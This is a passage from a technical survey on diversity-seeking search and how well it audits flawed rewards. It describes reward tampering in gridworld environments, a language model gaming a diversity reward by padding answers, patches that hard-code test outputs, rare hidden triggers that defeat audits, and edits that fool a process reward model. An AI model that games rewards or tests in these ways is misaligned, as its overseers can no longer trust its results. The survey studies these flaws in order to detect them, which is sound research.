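r(s, a) + w × 1[R(π) ≥ R* − ε] × (log q(z | s) − log p(z)),

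where r is the task reward, w sets the size of the diversity bonus, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A skill that scores badly earns only the task reward. It starts to earn the bonus when its return comes within ε of R*, which is the definition of the high-scoring set with an estimate in place of V*.

### Diversity subject to a minimum score

Zahavy and colleagues wrote the minimum score as a constraint in their 2021 paper. In the notation used here, the problem is to

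maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to V(πᵢ) ≥ αV* for every i.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best score, V*, that every policy must reach. At α = 1 only optimal policies qualify, and at α = 0.9 the search can accept a score up to 10% below the best to find a different policy. If rewards are never negative, α = 0 removes the constraint. When V* is positive, choosing α is the same as choosing a tolerance of ε = (1 − α)V*.

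Setting the threshold for a high score at a percentage of the best return doesn't work when returns are negative. The best policy that Kumar and colleagues trained on one task had a return of −72.3. Ninety per cent of that is −65.1, which is a higher score, so not even the best policy would qualify. Setting the threshold a fixed amount below the best return avoids this problem.

The 2021 algorithm builds its set one policy at a time. It trains the first on the task reward alone and uses that policy's score as V*. For each later policy, it computes a reward for differing from the policies already in the set, then trains the new policy to maximise that reward while scoring at least αV* on the task.

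DOMiNO, which Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, described a year later, trains the whole set together. The first policy still receives only the task reward and supplies the estimate of V*. Every other policy has its own weight on the task reward, which rises when the policy falls below αV* and drops when it is above. DOMiNO describes policy i by ψᵢ, the average of some features, such as joint positions and speeds, over everything the policy does. Its basic measure of diversity is

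½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²,

half the sum of the squared distances from each policy to its nearest neighbour.

One experiment trained policies to make a simulated two-legged robot stand. With α = 0.9, the ways of standing across ten policies included standing on both legs, on either leg, with the legs spread, and while stamping. Lowering α made the set of policies more diverse, regardless of how many it contained. The plot of diversity against α is perhaps the closest this work comes to measuring how underspecified an objective is, but its units are joint position and speed, which don't show which differences matter.

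A set can also be very diverse by this formula and still miss the behaviour that matters. On the 3-by-3 vase grid, let the features be the agent's average row and column over the five squares of its path, and let α = 1. If the search looks for two policies, the most distant pair is RRDD and DDRR, the two edge routes, which both leave the vase intact.

Adding a third policy doesn't fix this. Placing one policy on each edge route and one midway between them gives a diversity of 0.48, while placing two on one edge route and one on the other gives 0.64. The formula therefore scores a duplicate higher than a route through the middle.

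The researchers also tested a formula that makes policies repel each other up to a chosen distance ℓ₀ and attract each other beyond it. With a suitable ℓ₀, this would put the third policy midway between the edge routes. That policy could be a path through the centre, or it could flip a coin to choose between the two edge routes, which gives the same average position but never touches the vase. In the experiments, the policies in each set ended up ℓ₀ apart, so the researchers had partly chosen how diverse the sets would be. Using the formula for measurement would require raising ℓ₀ until the search could no longer find policies that far apart.

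Methods that fix the weight on diversity in advance can be even more misleading. Zahavy and colleagues found that maximizing a weighted sum of score and diversity produced sets of policies with either almost no diversity or almost no quality. When they tried SMERL's rule with DOMiNO's diversity measure, the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies gave no diversity for other numbers of policies. An investigator who saw only the runs with no diversity might conclude that the objective was not underspecified.

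### What the robot experiments measured

This work aimed to make agents more robust, since an agent that knows several ways to do a task can switch to another when the environment changes. Kumar and colleagues trained five SMERL policies on each of three simulated robots, then added an obstacle, applied a force to a joint, or disabled some motors. They ran each policy once in the changed environment, picked the one with the highest return, and tested it five more times. SMERL did at least as well as both a single standard policy and a set of five trained without the diversity bonus. When the changes were large, all the methods failed on most tasks.

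The returns of the individual policies are more informative about underspecification. These are from a task in which the robot runs to a target while a force briefly acts on one joint:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
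| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

Policies 1 and 4 were less than 10 points apart without the force but more than 1,000 apart at a force of 300. Policy 3 had the lowest return in the original environment and the highest at a force of 500. The original score was a poor guide to how these policies would perform in other environments. But the table covers only five policies, which the algorithm had rewarded for being different, so it can't show how common such differences are among all the policies with similar scores.

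The DOMiNO experiments tested each of ten policies in ten runs of a changed environment, then tested the best one in 40 more. DOMiNO earned as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task when the change was small, and about 1.5 to 2 times as much when the change was large.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that every deterministic policy within ε of the best return is optimal in some altered version of the environment where it behaves exactly as before. An agent that had learned all of these policies would therefore have an optimal policy for every alteration of that kind. Five or ten policies are a small fraction of the high-scoring set, so an improvement in robustness does not measure the set's size.

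These experiments also use the reward both to choose the best policy and to grade it, so they don't test whether the reward itself is right. If the delivery robot has learned to circle its marker in both directions and an obstacle blocks one of them, it can switch to the other and keep its score, and a robustness test would count that as a success. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictability of their method depends on how well the reward matches the intended task. Their tasks used ordinary benchmark rewards, so separate tests on rewards known to be flawed are needed to find out whether a diverse search exposes a bad reward.

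### What each descriptor leaves out

On the vase grid, the six shortest paths look like this under five descriptors:

| Descriptor | Distinct values | Paths that share a value |
|---|---|---|
| Final square | 1 | All six |
| Average position | 5 | RDDR and DRRD |
| Sequence of moves | 6 | None |
| Occupancy measure | 6 | None |
| State of the vase | 2 | The two edge paths, and the four central paths |

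Final position is easy to record and common in maze experiments, but it omits everything that happens along the way. With this descriptor, the vase objective appears fully specified.

Recording the sequence of actions separates all six paths, but it also separates policies whose differences have no effect. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that grips a cup more or less tightly without moving it. For this reason, their classifier uses states rather than actions. Recording actions can also miss real differences, because the same actions can have different results when the environment is partly random.

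An occupancy measure does not record the order of events and gives little weight to brief ones, as with the robot that opened a letter. The 2021 version of the constrained method uses long-run averages, which give no weight to anything that happens only once. Averages of features lose even more information. For example, a car that holds a steady 50 km/h has the same average speed as one that spends half its time at 100 km/h and half at a standstill.

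Learned features are attractive when the raw observations are camera images, because a difference between pixels may mean very little. In the standing task, Zahavy and colleagues used the internal representation of the agent's own network as a descriptor. Measured in the original joint features, sets trained on the learned features scored 1.01 for diversity, against 1.21 for sets trained on the joint features. Measured in the learned features, the sets trained on them scored 2.35, against 2.14 for the others. Each set did better on the features it had trained with, but the gaps were modest. However, the joint features already described everything of interest in this task. A network trained to earn a reward may well discard details that don't affect the reward, such as a vase that the reward ignores.

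### Language models trained to give varied answers

Recent work applies similar ideas to language models, because reinforcement learning often leaves a model giving nearly the same answer every time. For example, in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the reward alone recommended Tokyo 97 times in 100 when asked for a city to visit, and New York the other three times.

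They then added two diversity terms. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When the term was the average distance between embeddings, the model named four cities, and two of them made up 85 of the 100 answers. Two clusters that are far apart are enough to make the average distance large.

The researchers' own method, DQO, uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the answers. For two answers with embeddings of length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity, so it is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. In a larger group, any duplicate makes the determinant 0. DQO uses a softened version to keep training stable. DQO produced 11 cities.

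The same prompt produced two, four or eleven distinct answers depending on the training method, far fewer than the number of cities a person could reasonably recommend. DQO is also sensitive to its settings, because it adds diversity to the reward and sets no minimum score. On a set of general instructions, reducing the softening term from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct words from 0.28 to 0.57 but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

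*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce varied answers. Many systems now generate a large number of candidate solutions and search among them, which works badly if the candidates are all alike. The model writes several answers at once, and each gets a list of scores, such as one for each software test. The method draws random weights for the tests, takes the score of the best answer under those weights, and averages over many draws. With three tests, two copies of an answer that passes the first two score 0.67 on average. Replacing one copy with an answer that passes the last two raises this to 0.83. In an evolutionary search over programming problems, a model trained this way solved some that a conventionally trained model could not.

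The method treats answers with identical lists of scores as the same answer. A patch that fixes a bug and a patch that hard-codes the expected outputs both pass every test, so both score (1, 1, 1). Once a set contains either one, adding the other does not raise the set's score. The method can therefore find solutions that pass, but it can't detect the difference between these two patches, which is what an auditor of the tests would be looking for.

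GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to underspecification in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that varied answers are sensible when the reward is uncertain, for instance because a prompt doesn't make clear what the user wants. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards, sample several answers and, for each reward, count only the best one. If m rewards are equally likely and each favours a different answer, the best policy gives each of those answers with probability 1/m. The amount of variety then has a clear meaning, but it comes from the distribution the designer supplied, so it cannot reveal an interpretation the designer left out.

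They also criticise diversity bonuses, and a small example shows why. Suppose answer A earns 1 and answer C earns 0. The training method draws two answers and multiplies each reward by the distance between them, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A model that always answers A earns nothing, because its answers never differ. A model that answers A and C equally often earns 0.25 per answer on average, so the bonus ranks it higher even though it is wrong half the time.

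One remedy is to reward diversity only when the answer is good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that does this, intended for tasks such as creative writing and generating scientific ideas. A reward model scores each answer, and the answer earns a diversity reward only if its score passes a threshold calculated from five of the original model's answers to the same prompt. This resembles setting the threshold from a demonstrated solution. The method also penalises excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting, which can make answers look more varied without making them more useful. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before training.

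### Gaming the diversity term

A minimum score does little to prevent meaningless diversity if the score covers only part of the answer. Chen and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. The model learned to earn the first reward by solving the problem and then raise the second by adding irrelevant text. In one case, it correctly calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins, then added an unrelated multiple-choice question about the digits of a sum of powers of five.

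The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model learned to add text that was only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating the length of Bobby's lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The search had found a real gap in the objective, since a reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the rest of the response. Someone auditing that reward would want to know about the gap. But the same behaviour would ruin a count of different solutions, because one correct solution can have any number of irrelevant endings, and each would count as a new policy if the descriptor were based on the whole text. Basing the descriptor only on the text before the final answer would remove these false differences, but it would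 also hide the gap.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the final-answer check with a reward model that scored the entire response, and the padding did not appear. They list the need for such a model as a limitation, because much training on reasoning tasks uses only a final-answer check. The replacement also changes what the search measures, because any remaining variety is what the reward model allows, which may be quite different from what the original check allowed.

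## What an incomplete search can establish

If a search finds an exploit, meaning a policy that reaches the threshold but that the objective's author would reject, then the objective permits something it shouldn't, regardless of how the policy was found. A search that finds no exploit establishes much less, because there may be one among the policies it never tried. Software testers have long had the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and tries to improve on it by estimating how likely further testing is to find something new. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about the untried cases, and some natural assumptions are false.

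### One branch in a thousand

Shihab and colleagues, who proposed the capacity measure described earlier, built an environment in which a partial search is nearly useless. The agent starts at a root, and the environment sends it at random down one of M long branches. At every step it can take action 0 or action 1. Both lead to the same next state and every step earns a reward of 1, so every policy is optimal. The class under audit contains M policies, where policy i takes action 1 all along branch i and action 0 on every other branch.

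An auditor receives one of these policies, drawn at random, and must identify it. The auditor can name any state and learn which action the policy takes there. The policy takes action 1 only in states on its own branch, so each answer of 0 eliminates just one candidate.

After n queries on different branches, the auditor has hit the right branch with probability n/M. Otherwise, M − n candidates remain and the auditor has to guess, which works with probability 1/(M − n). The total chance of success is

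n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

No order of queries can do better than this, because the branches look alike until one gives the odd answer. With M = 1,024, a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. An auditor who stops after 100 succeeds less than one time in ten. If the auditor has to catch the policy taking action 1, a lucky guess doesn't count, so the chance of success after n queries is n/M, and reaching 90% takes 922 queries.

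The auditor in this example already has a complete list of the policies, so a perfect archive of everything the objective permits would not shorten the audit of any one policy. The same arithmetic applies to a search for exploits. Suppose action 1 causes damage on only one branch, and the reward ignores it. A search that tries action 1 on one branch at a time, with no hint about where to look, has probability n/M of finding the damage within n tries.

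A large high-scoring set is not always this hard to audit. On the 6-by-6 grid with 252 shortest paths, an auditor can ask what the policy does in the first square, move to the square that action leads to, and ask again. The auditor learns the whole path in 10 queries. On an 8-by-8 grid, 14 queries identify one path out of 3,432.

The two environments differ in how much each answer reveals. Half of the 252 grid paths start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates 126 of them. Shihab and colleagues prove a general version of the bound. If every query has a standard answer that all but at most b of the M policies would give, the chance of success after n queries is at most (nb + 1)/M. In the branching environment, b is 1. On the grid, b is at least 126, so the bound exceeds 1 after two queries and no longer limits the auditor.

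Audits get much harder when the auditor sees only one sampled action at a time. Suppose a policy normally takes action 1 half the time, but may take it 52% of the time in one of 1,024 possible trigger states. Shihab and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to tell whether such a trigger exists grows in proportion to the number of possible trigger states divided by the square of the difference in probability. In this example, that is 1,024/0.02², or about 2.6 million samples, up to a constant factor.

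These bounds apply to an auditor who can only observe actions. Someone who can read the policy's code might spot the odd branch immediately. Shihab and colleagues designed the environment to isolate this difficulty and don't claim that ordinary tasks resemble it. But a policy that misbehaves only in one rare situation resembles the branches more than the grid, and those are the policies an auditor most needs to find.

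### Coverage bounds the average but not the worst case

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what can be concluded from the coverage figure that a diversity-seeking search usually reports. Coverage of 96% does not mean 96% of the way to safety. Shihab is the first author of both papers, so they are not independent work, but the proofs of the branch bound and the coverage results are each only a few lines long and easy to check.

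Shihab and Afrin give each cell of the archive a severity between 0 and 1, which is the size of the worst exploit in it. They suppose that someone has found the exploits in a fraction ρ of the cells and repaired the scorer, so that no exploit in those cells is now worse than ε. Let U be the highest severity in the remaining cells, including any harm that the repair caused there. It follows that:

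- the average severity is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)U;
- at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the cells have a severity above ε;
- the worst severity is at most ε or U, whichever is larger.

The first two bounds improve as coverage rises, but the third does not contain ρ. To prove that no formula based on coverage alone could bound the worst severity, Shihab and Afrin imagine a grid in which every cell is equally bad. Repairing all but one of the cells leaves the worst severity unchanged.

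They illustrate this on an artificial 24-by-24 grid (576 cells). Its severities form a few smooth peaks with some added noise, scaled so that the worst is 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid and, at several points, set the severity of every cell it had reached to 0.0167. The last column below applies the first bound to their results.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst severity left | Bound on the average |
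|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells remained, and one of them still had a severity of 0.62. At 99.8%, only one cell remained, and its severity was nine times that of the repaired cells.

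This example favors the search by assuming that reaching a cell is enough to repair everything in it. In a real archive, a cell can contain many policies, and the search may have tried only a few. The worst exploit found in a cell is a lower bound on the cell's severity, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Shihab and Afrin therefore separately count the cells where the search has tried a policy, those where it has found an exploit, and those where someone has established a limit on the harm. Only the last count can serve as ρ, and search alone cannot supply it.

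The average also weights all cells equally. If training is much more likely to end in some cells than in others, the bound still holds with each cell weighted by its probability, but this requires knowing those probabilities.

### What a worst-case guarantee needs

Shihab and Afrin do prove a worst-case bound, under two further conditions. The first concerns the distance between cases. Take every possible case, measure how far it is from the nearest one that the auditor has checked, and call the largest of these distances the covering radius, r. The second condition is smoothness: severity must not change by more than L for each unit of distance. If every checked case has a severity of at most ε, then every case has a severity of at most

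ε + L × r.

Any unchecked case is within r of a checked one, and severity can rise by at most L × r over that distance, so no case can have a severity above ε + L × r. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.2, for example, the bound is 0.12.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The number of checks needed for a given radius multiplies with each added feature, as the number of archive cells does. Smoothness is harder to defend, because exploits often depend on an exact detail. In the branching environment, suppose one branch has a severity of 1, the others have a severity of 0, and any two branches are at distance 1. Then L is 1, and leaving even one branch unchecked makes r equal to 1. The bound is therefore still at least 1, as it was before any checks.

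Shihab and Afrin found a similar pattern when they put numbers from a real reward model into the formula. Their archive had 25 cells, made from five types of edit at five strengths, and any two edits of different types were at least 1 apart. The result was 0.48 whether they counted the worst 5 cells as checked or the worst 20, because neither group included every type of edit. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They present these figures as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. Their value of L was the steepest change they had observed, so the true value could be higher, and their distance measure ignored differences between edits in the same cell.

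### How much a random sample rules out

Random sampling offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on smoothness or distance. Suppose a sampler produces an exploit with probability ε on each draw, independently of the other draws. The chance that k draws all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. For this chance to be at most δ, the number of draws must be at least

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 298.1, so 299 draws are enough. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the same formula for programs written by language models and rounds the figure to 300.

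| Draws with no exploit | Exploit rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 25 | above 11% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3 million | above one in a million |

Here, 95% confidence means that if exploits were more common than the stated rate, a set of draws with this few exploits would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that no exploit exists.

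Work on coding models often uses ten samples, which cannot rule out behavior that occurs up to a quarter of the time. Richter and Papadakis report that ten answers to each of 378 short programming problems cost about $13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimate that 300 answers to each would cost over $391. Taking 300 samples is practical for one benchmark, but much less so for a large software project or for robot policies that each take hours to train.

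Random draws are also less efficient than a systematic check. In the branching environment, an auditor who chooses which branches to query needs 922 queries for a 90% chance of seeing the odd action. An auditor who watches ordinary runs, each of which takes a random branch, needs 2,357 runs, because many of them repeat branches already seen.

The guarantee covers only the sampler that produced the draws, which may show only a small part of the behavior the objective allows. On the vase grid, 300 runs in which the vase stays intact, all from the learner that always goes right, would correctly show that this learner breaks the vase less than 1% of the time, even though most of the paths the objective permits break it.

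### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

A random sample also contains some evidence about what it missed. If many kinds of behaviour have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species can be the path it takes through the program's code. In a search over policies, each policy would correspond to an animal and its archive cell to the animal's species.

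Suppose an investigator trains 100 policies independently and sorts them into 12 kinds. Five kinds appear once, two appear twice, and the rest are more common. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next policy will be of a new kind is

f₁ / n = 5/100 = 5%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of samples. The reasoning is that any of the 100 policies could have come last. Five of them would then have been new, since nothing else in the sample was like them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

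The Chao1 estimator addresses how many kinds there are in total. It adds an estimate of the unseen kinds to the S kinds already found:

S + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 0.99 × 25/4 ≈ 18,

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. About six kinds are therefore still missing. The ecologist Anne Chao derived the formula as a lower bound, because a sample can contain almost no trace of kinds that are much rarer than the ones in it.

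Böhme demonstrated both estimators on a program that decodes JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new kind, so Böhme argues that the Good–Turing figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The argument applies to exploits only if someone would recognise an exploit when the search produced it. If a patch that passes its tests by exploiting them goes into the same cell as a legitimate patch and nobody reads the code, the exploit isn't counted as a new kind.

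When someone inspects every sample, the simpler sampling bound is usually tighter than the Good–Turing estimate. After 100 independent draws with no exploit, the bound rules out exploit rates above 3%, whereas the Good–Turing estimate in the example was 5%. Good–Turing is more useful for estimating how much behaviour is still unseen, including behaviour no one would object to.

Counting becomes less reliable when each sample can contribute many new features at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program whose rarely used section contains about a thousand pieces of code. When the 100th test first enters that section, the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100,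 or 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same problem would arise if an investigator counted every newly visited state as a separate discovery, since one policy that enters a new room can visit dozens of new states.

### Searches that learn as they go

Both estimators assume that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same throughout the search. Effective searches are designed to break this assumption. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments keeps any input that reaches new code and makes altered copies of it, so each discovery makes related ones more likely. MAP-Elites does the same with the policies in its archive. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and develop new estimators that allow for the rising chance of finding a particular error.

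The bias can make a search look finished when it isn't. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's runs, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. One run in a separate set on the same program appeared to level off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Böhme explains that such jumps can happen when the fuzzer generates a particular value, such as a file identifier, that lets it reach a whole new region of the program. An exploit that depends on one unusual first step would be hard to find for much the same reason.

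The estimate is sometimes too high as well. In the table above, a formula meant to give a lower bound gives a total of 6,371 paths when applied to the 12-hour figures, 18% more than the 5,408 it gives after a week.

Böhme found that the errors shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. He ran it ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours a run. The average error in the estimated total fell to 10% or less after 12 hours for four of the programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But nobody knew the true number of paths, so he measured error against the estimate at 100 hours. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) call this lack of known answers the main obstacle to testing such estimators. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, describe existing estimators as sometimes inaccurate and unstable,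 with estimates that are often too high.

These estimates are less reliable for policy searches than for fuzzers. A fuzzer can try a million inputs in a few minutes, which gives the early bias time to fade, while the diversity experiments on robots trained five or ten policies at a time. A finished MAP-Elites archive is also a poor sample to count from, because it keeps one policy per cell. Every kind therefore appears exactly once, and f₁/n is always 1, however thorough the search was. The investigator would need a log of every policy the search tried, including the ones it discarded. Even then, a method that rewards policies for being different will produce few repeats, which raises the estimate of how many kinds remain unfound.

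An investigator can sensibly search first and sample afterwards. An adaptive search is better at finding exploits, and any exploit it finds is conclusive however biased the search was. To bound the exploits that remain, the investigator can then fix a sampling procedure in advance, such as ordinary training from fresh random seeds, and draw from it without letting earlier results influence later draws. The sampling bound and the Good–Turing estimate apply only to that procedure, so a different training method would need its own sample.

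## Diversity search tried on rewards known to be flawed

Researchers can check whether a diversity-seeking search would expose a bad objective by running the search on an objective they already know is flawed. Few have done this. The closest experiments mostly test whether a search finds exploits that ordinary training misses, or whether it keeps the intended solution when an exploit scores higher. None were designed to estimate how underspecified an objective is, but some were reported in enough detail to show how such an estimate would behave.

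### Keeping the intended solution

A 2023 study of evolutionary algorithms examined reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward or its own observations instead of doing the task. The researchers used two environments from the suite that began with *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment gives the agent a visible reward and also computes a safety score hidden from both the agent and the search.

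In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns a point for every step that the diamond spends in the goal area and loses a point for every step that a rock spends there. Stepping on one square reverses the sign for rocks, and stepping on another reverses it for the diamond. Once the agent reverses the sign for rocks, the diamond and one rock together earn 2 points a step, twice what the intended solution earns. In Tomato Watering, the agent earns points for plants that look watered, and the plants dry out at random. Stepping on a certain square puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every plant look watered. Both rewards are misspecified because the exploit scores higher than the intended behavior.

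The study compared four algorithms. NEAT, a standard method for evolving neural networks, selected policies only for reward, while novelty search ignored reward. MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition are quality-diversity methods, which select for both difference and score. Local competition means comparing each policy's score only with those of policies that behave similarly. Each algorithm ran ten times in each environment, with a million evaluations per run. An evaluation is an episode of 100 steps, so each run used about a hundred times the million steps that *AI Safety Gridworlds* gave its own agents.

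The researchers first used descriptors designed for each task. For Rocks and Diamonds, the descriptor was the final positions of the diamond and each rock. For Tomato Watering, it was the number of plants watered and the number of squares visited. They then repeated the experiments with generic descriptors based only on the agent's moves. The table shows whether the final populations contained the intended behaviour.

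| Algorithm | Rocks, task descriptor | Rocks, generic | Tomatoes, task descriptor | Tomatoes, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT (uses no descriptor) | No | – | No | – |
| Novelty search | In all ten runs | No | Partly | No |
| Local competition | In all ten runs | In many runs | Close to human level | No |
| MAP-Elites | In all ten runs | In many runs | Close to human level | No |

NEAT's best policies all clustered around the highest-scoring exploit, which pushes the rocks into the goal area along with the diamond. The quality-diversity methods kept the intended solution, which leaves only the diamond in the goal area. In these methods a policy competes only with others that leave the objects in similar places, so the intended solution did not have to beat the exploit.

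These methods also set no minimum score. The intended solution to Rocks and Diamonds scores 93, so a rule that every policy must reach 90% of the best score found would have discarded it once any policy scored above about 103, which is easy with tampering. Methods that search for diversity among near-optimal policies would therefore have failed here with their usual settings.

This is good evidence that diversity can preserve an intended solution, but it is little evidence about whether diversity helps find exploits. NEAT found the tampering without any help from diversity, and a designer who watched its best policy would have seen the problem. The archive was useful because it still contained an alternative. The researchers showed that someone could find it by checking the policies in order of reward and discarding each one that tampers. This led to a safe policy in every population they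 tried, but they used the hidden score to recognise tampering. In a real task, a person would have to judge each policy.

The archive's contents also depended on when the search stopped. In Tomato Watering with the task descriptor, tampering policies became more common throughout the runs. The proportion of bad policies in an archive is therefore a poor estimate of how flawed the reward is.

### Different moves, same exploit

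Novelty search and the local competition method used the full list of 100 moves as their generic descriptor. MAP-Elites cannot build a grid with 100 dimensions, so it used the number of times the agent chose each of the four directions. Neither descriptor requires knowledge of the task, which would be a great advantage if the descriptors worked.

Rewarding policies for choosing different moves worked surprisingly well in Rocks and Diamonds, where the quality-diversity methods ended with a larger share of their populations near the intended solution than they had with the task descriptor. It failed in Tomato Watering, where every policy in the local competition method's final populations still put the bucket on the agent's head.

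For example, suppose an agent reaches the bucket in 10 moves, and walls block two of the four directions from there. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so it can spend the remaining 90 steps pushing against either wall and keep the maximum reward. It can do this in 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) ways. Two of them chosen at random differ in about 45 of their 100 moves, so the search treats them as very different policies. The descriptor MAP-Elites uses has the same weakness, since the agent can divide its 90 pushes between the two walls in 91 ways, each with different move totals.

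Measuring spread by moves would give an enormous high-scoring set, even though every policy in it did the same thing. It would also show no disagreement about whether to water the plants, which is the only difference that matters here. The measurement would therefore be too high or too low, depending on what it was supposed to measure. One partial check is to describe the finished archive using features that the search did not use. Counting the plants each policy watered would have revealed the problem immediately, but an investigator would have to think of that feature first.

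The researchers attribute the different results to how hard tampering is in each environment. Reaching the bucket is much easier than learning to water plants, so the search converged on variations of reaching the bucket. In Rocks and Diamonds, profitable tampering takes more skill than pushing the diamond into place. A generic descriptor did well when the exploit was hard to find and badly when it was easy, and a designer who doesn't know the exploit can't tell which case applies.

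### Ten ways to beat a goalkeeper

The best evidence that diversity helps to find exploits comes from a commercial video game. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacking player with a reward for scoring, plus smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the goal and taking promising shots. A method of scoring that works too reliably may be an exploit, which the developers would want to fix before release.

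Ordinary training found only two strategies in 20 runs with different random seeds. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. The researchers then trained agents one after another, and each new agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. Two such searches each found the original two strategies and eight more in their first ten rounds.

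The 20 ordinary runs also show the limits of the statistical estimates in the previous section. No strategy appeared just once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another run would find a new strategy is zero. The simpler sampling bound rules out only unseen strategies that ordinary training would reach more than about 14% of the time. Both figures may describe ordinary training accurately, but the reward allows at least ten strategies. Some of these may score much less often than the original two, since the search kept any strategy that scored in at least 10% of attempts.

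When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The researchers had used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. They don't report how many known exploits the search missed, so its detection rate is unknown. People still had to separate the exploits from legitimate ways to score.

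The number of strategies is harder to interpret. In a longer search of 30 rounds, the first ten rounds added ten strategies, the next ten added six and the last ten added three. Each search found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found, so the longer search missed at least one even though it seemed to be running out of new ones. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that an exploit's absence from a new search after a repair does not prove that the repair worked.

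The descriptor caused problems too. One agent learned to shoot from two places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle. Later agents could still earn rewards for those shots, so the search could count the same strategy twice. Other agents found ways to score without shooting. The original setup recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so the researchers had to change it.

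### Padding that fools a reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, and developers use such models to choose between solutions or train other models. Shihab and Afrin tested their ideas about coverage by attacking one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and edited the text around it. An edit counted as an exploit if the wrong solution scored higher than the correct original.

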